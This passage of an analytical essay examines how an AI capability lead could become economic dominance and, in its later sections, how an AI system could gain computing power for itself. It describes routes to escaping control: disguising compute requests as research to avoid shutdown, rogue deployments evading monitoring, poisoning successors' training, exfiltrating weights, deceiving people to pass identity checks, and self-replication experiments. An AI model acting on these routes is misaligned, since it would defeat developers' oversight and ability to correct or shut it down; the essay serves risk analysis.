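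Among the followers, researchers can best measure open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines a model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The lag always grows between releases and drops when a strong new model appears, a pattern that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also describes. An average is therefore more informative than the figure for any one day.

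The lag is generally longer for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and Barry assessed its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Time behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 3 December | General index | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (American), 3 December | General index | 177 days | Raschka |
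| Best available, average since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best available | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

A rival that is only months behind can be much less capable. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 per cent overall in a British and American government assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

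The evidence on whether the lag is growing is mixed. Epoch AI's estimate of the average rose from three months to four, a change too small to establish a trend. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, previously 6 to 10 months, had narrowed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

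There is no sign yet of a leader pulling away, even though Anthropic's pace has apparently doubled. A fairly steady lag in months fits Kokotajlo's identical cars, where followers speed up later by about as much as the leaders. It would also mean that each month of lag now covers more capability. But all these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, and a leader could have reached the same scores much earlier in private. Followers have also been able to learn from those models, and might fall behind quickly if the leaders stopped selling them.

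### Closed laboratories and shared results

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models what happens when laboratories exchange results. Each laboratory has a reproduction number, which works much like r for a single company. Improvements build on one another if the number is above 1, and their effect fades if it is below 1.

A group of laboratories can be above 1 even when each laboratory is below 1, if each one's results help the others enough. In Davidson and colleagues' model, software and chips can accelerate together in the same way.

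Burtsev compares three arrangements. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader is exactly at 1 while the others are below it. In the second, all the laboratories are below 1 but share a lot. In the third, rival blocs put in more effort but share results slowly and unevenly. He measures the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, and then from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more capable.

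| Arrangement | Research effort | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing blocs | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

In Burtsev's model, the gap between the closed laboratories grows gradually, as small differences in their internal feedback add up over many rounds. The passage from AGI to ASI is fastest under open exchange, even though that case has the least research effort. Burtsev says all the strategic parameters are illustrative, and he chose strong exchange for the open case, so the result shows what sharing could do if it were that strong. The dates mean little, because he set the basic timescale to fit expert surveys that put AGI around 2050.

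Sharing technology extensively would presumably help prevent dominance by making it harder for any one laboratory to pull ahead, but it could also bring superintelligence sooner and leave everyone less time to prepare.

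## How a capability lead could become economic dominance

A company that is a few months ahead in AI has a better product, but it has no power over anyone yet. To turn its lead into economic dominance, it would have to sell the AI's work, spend the income on chips, electricity and eventually robots, use those to produce more and better AI, and do this faster than its rivals. This loop is slower than the software loop because it depends on customers, suppliers and builders, but the resulting lead is harder to copy because a rival that copies the leader's methods still needs data centres to match.

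### From revenue to chips

The first half of the loop is already running. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was profitable on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). By 31 October its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion. The company has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

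Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year, which is more than its annual revenue run rate. It is therefore committing revenue that it doesn't have yet. The same filing warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*). If that happens, the contracts meant to secure Anthropic's lead could become a burden.

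So far the money has bought a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's total was tripling each year. If the two companies started with 20 per cent and their combined compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's tripled, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five.

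Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers in December 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Compute used (central estimate) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
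| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year for one of its data centres and part of another. Compute is highly concentrated, but the companies with the most chips often don't have the best models. A developer that wanted to dominate would have to buy the machines or sign long contracts with their owners, who could raise the rent.

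### RAND's model of a lead that keeps growing

Economists usually expect a technological lead to shrink as others copy the technology. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when a lead would grow instead. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead over a follower until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time.

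The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (T), how widely they have deployed it (D) and how much hardware they have to run it on (H). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the two are equal. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and in slightly simplified notation, the gaps change each year by

T′ = aT + βD

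D′ = ρT − dD

H′ = μY − hH

Y is the gap in income, which equals T + D if investment responds quickly. The numbers d and h measure how fast the gaps in deployment and hardware close by themselves. β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ measures how much of an income advantage goes into hardware. Another term stops deployment from getting far ahead of hardware, and the leader learns only from AI that it has the chips to run.

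The most important number is a, which measures how the size of the technology gap affects its growth. If the follower catches up by copying, a is negative. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. If better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, a is positive and the gap grows faster as it gets larger, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

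A lead can also grow when a is negative. Suppose the gaps in technology and deployment both stand at 1, and each would shrink by 0.2 a year on its own. If wide deployment adds 0.3 a year to the technology gap, and better technology adds 0.3 a year to the deployment gap, both gaps grow by 0.1. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. It occurs when the product of the two boosts, β × ρ, is larger than the product of the two rates of decay. Here the products are 0.09 and 0.04.

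The remaining route depends on scarce hardware. A chip shortage at first limits how widely the leader can deploy AI. But the leader is richer, so it can add hardware faster than the follower, deploy more AI, learn more from it and earn more. The shortage then protects the leader, which Sytsma calls a hardware moat. This moat can hold even when the underlying technology spreads fairly freely.

### How often the lead became dominance

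Nobody knows the values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. Each run covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Sytsma's benchmark for extreme dominance was a hundredfold gap in income, which requires the leader's annual growth rate to be about 26 percentage points higher than the follower's.

About half the runs reached economic dominance. The share ranged from 39 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 per cent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. In another 20 to 24 per cent of runs, the two economies converged. In the rest, the gap was widening so slowly that the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after 20 years, a lead few people would call dominance.

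| What drove the gap | Runs that reached a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion present | 1,942 |
| Hardware moat | 80 |
| Development flywheel | 2 |

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. The 82 runs in the last two rows support the claim that it is not necessary. Pure flywheels are rare because growing deployment soon runs into a hardware shortage, and the hardware moat then becomes the main source of the advantage.

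The frequencies are much weaker evidence about the real world, because they depend on the ranges. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs, or roughly 2,500, had an intelligence explosion from the start. Nearly four in five of these reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in eighteen of the 1,500 or so runs without an explosion. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely should therefore expect extreme dominance in far fewer than half of all cases.

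The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough estimate. Sytsma took Forethought's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and supposed that automation would make this four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap after rivals had copied what they could. He gives some evidence for the half, but the quarter is a guess about the same question on which Kokotajlo and his critics disagreed.

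### Why a follower does better to act early

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows both its research and its construction of new capacity. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and similar measures. The figures are for the strongest version of each policy:

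| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against the hardware moat because it weakens several links of the loop at once, often by enough to make the gap shrink again. Against an intelligence explosion, it mostly delays the growth of the gap. The strongest version lowers *a* by only 0.06, so a lead that reinforced itself at 0.30 still does so at 0.24. "Avoided" also means only that the gap stayed below a hundredfold until year 20.

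Acting early generally helps the follower more because the gap compounds. Suppose the leader's income advantage grows by 50 per cent each year, and a policy cuts that growth to 30 per cent. If the follower acts when the leader is twice as rich, it delays the hundredfold gap by more than five years. If it waits until the leader is fifty times as rich, the delay is less than a year. Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, says that early, weak action beats later, stronger action. The full results are less uniform, since strong denial against a hardware moat works about equally well over a range of early starting points.

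The follower would have some time in most cases. The median run took about 10 years to reach the hundredfold gap with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one, though a few runs with an explosion took only three. But the follower would have to identify the cause before choosing a policy.

All of this assumes that AI stays under human control and reliably does what its operators intend. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers at every task, and it leaves out trade in goods, alliances and companies with the power to set prices. Its equations are linear, so a gap that starts to grow never stops growing. Sytsma notes that if followers put more effort into copying the leader as they fell further behind, the gap might settle at a very large but finite size. The model measures income, so it doesn't establish whether a hundredfold income advantage would let the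 leader command anyone.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson reaches a similar possibility with a much simpler equation in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries today grow at broadly similar percentage rates, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more workers, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output and more workers. Growth would accelerate, and larger economies would grow faster than small ones. (He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.)

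His equation for an economy's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the output at the start and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current output, so doubling an economy's size also doubles its growth rate. With k = 0.02, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 4 per cent a year and one of size 1 at 2 per cent:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
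|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.92 | 96% |

Neither economy harms the other, and the smaller one grows throughout. An observer would notice little in the first ten years, and most of the change comes in the last five. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 25, so, as with Ord's loops, it must stop describing anything real before then.

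One of several objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so a whole trading bloc may grow as one economy. Suppose a leader of size 2 faces three countries of size 1 each. If the three grow separately, the leader's share of world output rises from 40 per cent to about 90 per cent by year 24. If they trade so closely that they grow as one economy of size 3, they outgrow the leader, whose share falls to about 7 per cent by year 16. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc of all the others.

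The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The comparison presumably concerns the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times a quarter would be twice the world's output. If that ratio rose from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 per cent. A bloc could reach that share more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

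No country is self-sufficient either. Advanced chips pass through factories in many countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and could then outgrow the rest. It might also threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, or separate gradually. This is the weaker of his replies, because his example conveniently assumes that every country loses the same share. A country that depended on foreign chip-making machines for its AI could lose much more than its trading partners.

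Davidson is fairly convinced by the diffusion objection, which is that the leader's technology would spread to others. Followers can copy software and take apart any robot or phone they manage to buy. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. He imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany.

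To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort. It might come from allies that want to outgrow authoritarian countries and extend existing controls on chip exports, or from a small group that has taken over a country in a coup. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it tried hard enough to stop diffusion, but he doesn't know whether it would.

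Another objection is that breaking away sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, so they might all prefer that nobody broke away. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single government could stop parts of its own economy from splitting off.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is available only in space. Others would eventually catch up in technology, but a country that had taken 90 per cent of the solar system while it was ahead could keep that share.

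Davidson thinks it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally doubted that capital would double that fast, and expected each doubling to take about a year just after AI reaches human level. He later raised his estimate of the company's chances because it could first go through a software intelligence explosion and then use the far better AI to design its robots.

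### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Today a company gains little from building a second factory if it can't find workers for it. Robots would remove that limit. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks, after which the owner can buy another.

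To estimate the speed of the whole process, Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity used to make steel and the steel used to make machines. He calculated that, with the production methods of 2017, an economy could double at most about once a year if robots and AI did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. If half the output went to people instead, it would double every 20 months.

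The start would be much slower because the present economy makes a lot of consumer goods and comparatively little machinery, and would first have to shift towards machinery. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder uses electricity and other utilities to measure the economy's overall size, because producing anything takes energy. Utilities are also the slowest to expand of the sectors that growth depends on. In his main case, their output doubles after 4.3 years and again about two years later. Running all equipment day and night shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but adding realistic construction delays brings it back to about four.

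A few tasks that only people can do would not prevent this growth for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* asked who would buy all the goods. Another reader replied that factory owners might not need customers, because an arms race can absorb any amount of production.

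Binder's calculation starts from AI that can already do all human work at a competitive cost, which current AI cannot. The calculation is best read as an estimate of what factories and materials would allow. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, similarly objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

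Binder notes that if production doubled every year, a country that started two years before another would produce four times as much, including weapons. Its government would also need its citizens less, as taxpayers and as soldiers. He compares such a country to an oil state, whose rulers can ignore the public.

### Chips, electricity and building time

For now, computing power is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Even so, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026.

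AI investment can't keep growing at its recent rate unless the economy does too. It has been rising by about 70 per cent a year and is approaching 1 per cent of world output. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by 14. Epoch AI says that once the top developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would then have to more than double its investment every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, compute would still grow, but more slowly.

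Data centres also need electricity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier, and that the company forecasts a capacity in the low double digits for 2027. In Binder's model, the American electricity supply takes about four years to double even with robots doing all the work, so once data centres used a large share of that supply, they could not keep growing at OpenAI's pace for long.

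Construction takes years too. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Binder expects robot crews to work much faster and points out that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. But a chip factory is much harder to build than a car factory. Readers of his series pressed him on whether advanced chips would be the real bottleneck. He replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted that he had not investigated them in detail.

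These limits slow the leader down, but they don't necessarily help its rivals. If the leader has signed contracts for most of the new chips and power connections, a follower with equally good models has little new hardware to run them on. This is Sytsma's hardware moat. An early sign of it would be an increase in the leader's share of compute during a shortage.

### If the owner is an AI system

Sytsma and Davidson both treat wealth as something that countries or companies own and people control. Suppose instead that a misaligned AI system runs a group of firms, signs contracts through them and decides how they spend their profits. The firms would still count towards the national income of the country they were in, so its government could see its economic lead over foreign rivals grow without noticing that it controlled less and less of its own economy.

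The AI would also have no household to support and no shareholders it wished to please, so it could reinvest all its profits. At Binder's growth rates, its firms would then double in size every year, while everyone else, reinvesting half, would double every 20 months. If the AI's firms started with 1 per cent of the automated economy, they would own 14 per cent after ten years and 72 per cent after twenty, even with no better technology than anyone else. This assumes the economy could keep growing for that long. The advantage would be smaller if, as Binder expects, competition forced other firms to reinvest most of their profits.

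Diffusion might protect people less in this case. Davidson's argument relies on competing companies spreading technology by selling it, but copies of one AI with the same aims could agree not to sell technology that would help others catch up. His answer to the problem of precedent would also be weaker, because it assumes a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

On the other hand, an AI's property would be easier to take away than a country's. Since the law doesn't generally let an AI own a company, people would have to be the registered owners and directors. A court could freeze the accounts, and a cloud provider could end the lease on the machines the AI runs on. A state has no such options against a rival country. These measures remain useful only while somebody knows which firms the AI controls and the people with the authority to act can do without what those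 firms supply.

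## How an AI system could gain computing power for itself

An AI that secretly owned a group of firms would already have money and people to sign its contracts. A system that started with neither would first need computing power under its own control, because it can't act or improve itself without chips to run on.

### Why an AI might seek resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the usual argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources regardless of anyone else's safety. Nobody would have to program these aims into it, because the robot can't win games while it is off and wins more of them with more computing power. Bostrom generalised the idea as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very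 different final goals have reason to pursue the same few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their present aims, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.

An AI with a modest goal may still have an incentive to gain more resources. The economist Joshua Gans retells Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The AI can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it could always use more resources to check again. This assumes that the AI has no reason to avoid checking, and a developer could try to give it one by penalising the use of resources.

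In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the argument. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, knows where each action leads, and always follows the best plan for whatever rewards the states carry. They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many assignments of rewards.

Suppose the agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one final state, in which the agent is off. The right door leads to a corridor where the agent can later choose among three other final states. If the rewards for the four states are random and the agent is patient enough that the extra step doesn't affect its choice, the best state is behind the right door in three cases out of four. With 999 states behind the right door, the share is 99.9 per cent. The theorem extends this counting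 to any environment where the larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. For most ways of assigning the rewards, the best plan keeps more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

The theorem is based on counting possible goals, but training doesn't pick a goal at random. Developers can reward a model for stopping when they tell it to, which puts a high reward behind the left door, and the number of states behind the right one then no longer matters. Trained models are also far from perfect planners, though Turner and a co-author showed in 2022 that a similar result holds without perfect planning, as long as changing a system's goal can redirect it towards many different outcomes. But Turner also argued, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), that rewarding a model need not make it want reward. Training strengthens whatever computations came before the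 reward, and these might be a collection of habits with no overall plan.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions whether an agent that prefers to keep its options open will also seek resources. He found that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards choices that leave them more choices later, but have no general bias towards acquiring resources. More chips usually give an agent more options, but acquiring them can also prompt an investigation that may leave the agent with none.

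These objections weaken the claim that nearly any capable AI would seek resources, but training could still teach an AI to seek them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training agents on coding, hacking and games may give them a goal of gaining whatever capabilities make success more likely in general. A model that had practised on thousands of tasks where extra access helped could start looking for access even if Omohundro's argument were wrong.

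### Chips inside the developer

An AI that does research for its developer already has accounts, permission to run jobs on the company's chips, and a plausible reason to run code that nobody reads line by line. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, describes a hypothetical agent in this position that expects to be modified or shut down after its next evaluation. Over several weeks, the agent gains a larger share of the chips by submitting requests that look like ordinary research.

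Such an agent would succeed only if its jobs looked legitimate and the monitoring of its actions failed to flag them. It might not need many of a company's chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, a thousandth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have been equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. But compute is scarce inside AI companies, so researchers waiting for chips have a reason to ask what a job is for. Once someone finds the unauthorised jobs, the company can stop them, because it controls the machines.

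A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR's report on internal models at four companies found that agents could secretly start small rogue deployments, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation. Stopping them therefore depends on someone noticing enough to investigate.

### Influence over successors

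An agent that helps train the next model could try to pass on its own aims. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. To do this, an agent would need access to the training data, the programs that grade a model's answers, or the tests used to decide whether the model is ready. Research agents may have such access as part of their work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) tried a simple version of having an AI train another model. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could. The AI trained a small model from scratch after that single instruction, and tried several improvements when he asked for them. The model wasn't very good, but Conitzer didn't have to do any of the work.

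An AI with access to its successor's training could control the result only if it knew which changes produce the intended aims and could make those aims survive later rounds of training. Human developers can't yet do this reliably. A developer could detect the attempt by having people or an unrelated model inspect the training data, or by training a second model without the suspected AI's contributions and comparing the two. The developer could then discard the successor and return to an older model.

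These checks are much weaker if the AI being checked also carries them out. Some safety researchers hope to automate alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the aims people intend. Conitzer objects that if people automate it completely, building the system that does it will be their last alignment work, and he doubts they could do it well. He also doubts that human approval would help much. Experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program that labels a defendant "high-risk", and it would be harder still to overrule a superhuman AI's endorsement of its successor.

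An AI that succeeded would not need to steal chips, because the developer would give the successor its best hardware and probably its customers too. That is far more than the AI could hope to rent.

### Copies and money outside the developer

To survive a shutdown, an AI would need copies on machines its developer doesn't control. That requires the model file, enough memory on suitable chips to run it, and a way to restart when a machine fails. Moving a very large file out of a company may set off an alarm, and the owner of a hijacked machine may notice that its chips are busy. An open-weight model avoids the risk of setting off an alarm this way because its file is already public.

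One careless copy could reveal the rest, but finding them might not be enough to stop them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, points out that no single party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across an open network. The copies' actions might still be traceable to the organisation that first deployed them, even though nobody there was still overseeing them.

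An AI system that rents computers instead of hijacking them needs money. The agent in *Signals in the Noise* earns it by reporting software flaws for rewards and holds it in cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a bank account. It would still have to deal with cloud companies, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, reports that models struggled particularly with identity checks. An agent could hire or deceive a person to pass them, but that person might tell someone. Theft might bring in more money, but it would give victims and the police a reason to trace the payments.

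An AI could keep a few copies of itself running on small sums, but it would need far more money to compete with a frontier developer. An AI that earned a million dollars a day could cover about 2.4 per cent of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI for computing capacity. It would have to improve itself using only the computing power it could buy with that income, while the developer it had left continued to train better models on far more chips. Copies running outside the developer would be hard to eliminate, but they seem a poor starting point for dominance unless they can also gain access to a developer's chips or a great deal of money.

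### Gans's model of an AI that holds back

Gans asked whether an AI that wanted more power would dare to create the system needed to get it. He built on an economic model called the jungle, in which the strong simply take from the weak. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and anyone can seize everything that weaker people own. An AI starts with no strength and can buy a strength of y at a cost of c(y). If F(y) is the total wealth of everyone weaker than y, the AI is left with

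F(y) − c(y)

Suppose the world's wealth adds up to 1 and everyone has an equal share, so that an AI with strength y can take F(y) = y. The cost functions here are invented for the example. If strength costs y²/4, each increase brings in more than it costs, so the AI goes to y = 1, spends a quarter of the world's wealth on power and keeps the other three quarters. If strength costs y², the AI stops at y = 0.5, because any further increase would cost more than it brings in. Gans calls the first kind of outcome, in which an AI takes everything for the sake of some arbitrary goal, a paperclip apocalypse.

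Up to this point, Gans treats power as something the AI can simply buy. He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, so to gain power it must create one that specialises in gaining power. That offspring would want resources for its own purposes and would be more powerful than its parent. The paperclip AI would be in the same position as the people who built it, and could expect to lose everything it had. It would therefore make more paperclips if it never switched the offspring on. It would still create offspring to do research, because they could not take anything from it, and it would get its materials by trade.

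Gans argues that the parent couldn't rely on programming its offspring to hand over whatever it seized, because the offspring could never be certain that its job was finished. Since being switched off is irreversible, the offspring would have a reason to keep going and accumulating power, using resources the parent wanted for paperclips. He concedes that his argument fails for a single AI that can improve itself and stay committed to its original goals, and says he can't settle in this paper whether such an AI is possible.

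An AI that could verify its successor's aims would also escape the argument, because parent and offspring would then want the same thing. Perfect verification isn't even necessary. Suppose the parent can get resources T by trade and W from a faithful offspring, but loses everything if the offspring betrays it. If p is the probability that the offspring is faithful, the parent expects to gain from creating it whenever

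p × W > T

If conquest would bring a hundred times as much as trade, a parent that valued every paperclip equally would take the gamble at any chance of success above 1 per cent. A parent whose satisfaction rose only with the square root of its resources would need a chance above 10 per cent. If the parent expected people to replace it soon, it would expect almost nothing from trade, and almost any chance would be worth taking. In Gans's model, the parent holds back because betrayal is certain.

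The argument is strongest for successors produced by a new training run, whose aims an AI might find as hard to understand as people do. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that researchers were only beginning to analyse even simple decision-making systems, "let alone machines intelligent enough to design their own successors". The argument is weakest for exact copies, because an AI can run more copies of itself without designing new aims. Under Gans's model, a misaligned AI therefore has a reason to delay improving itself, but little reason to avoid copying itself.

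### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have studied whether models can copy themselves, first testing the separate steps and then the whole process. *RepliBench*, published by Black and colleagues in 2025, divides the job into obtaining resources, getting hold of the model file, installing copies and keeping them running. Its 86 tasks use simulated services where possible. The five models in the original study succeeded at many parts of the job but posed no credible threat of replicating. Later in 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models did well at obtaining compute and money but struggled to install copies and maintain access to them.

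In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that let the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Released | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
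| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 33% |

The percentages leave out refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, while Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own files, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. In another experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

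The rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months is striking, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But every target had a deliberate, easily exploited weakness and no defences, and the researchers had supplied machines with suitable chips. The agents didn't have to find money, pass an identity check or stay hidden. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control on its own (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

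The agents also copied models because people told them to. Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies on whether models would do so unprompted. In one, over half of the models tried to replicate when they had the necessary access and were under operational pressure. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Because these set-ups were artificial, it is hard to tell whether the models had a real aim or were playing out a familiar story.

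Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies for weaknesses of this kind. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies on it pointed in opposite directions. They rated the evidence for loss of control overall "weakly plausible". These ratings describe how good the evidence is, not how likely the outcomes are, and they cover models only up to mid-2025, before the sharp rise in the table. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions.

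Some companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases.

### The Hugging Face incident

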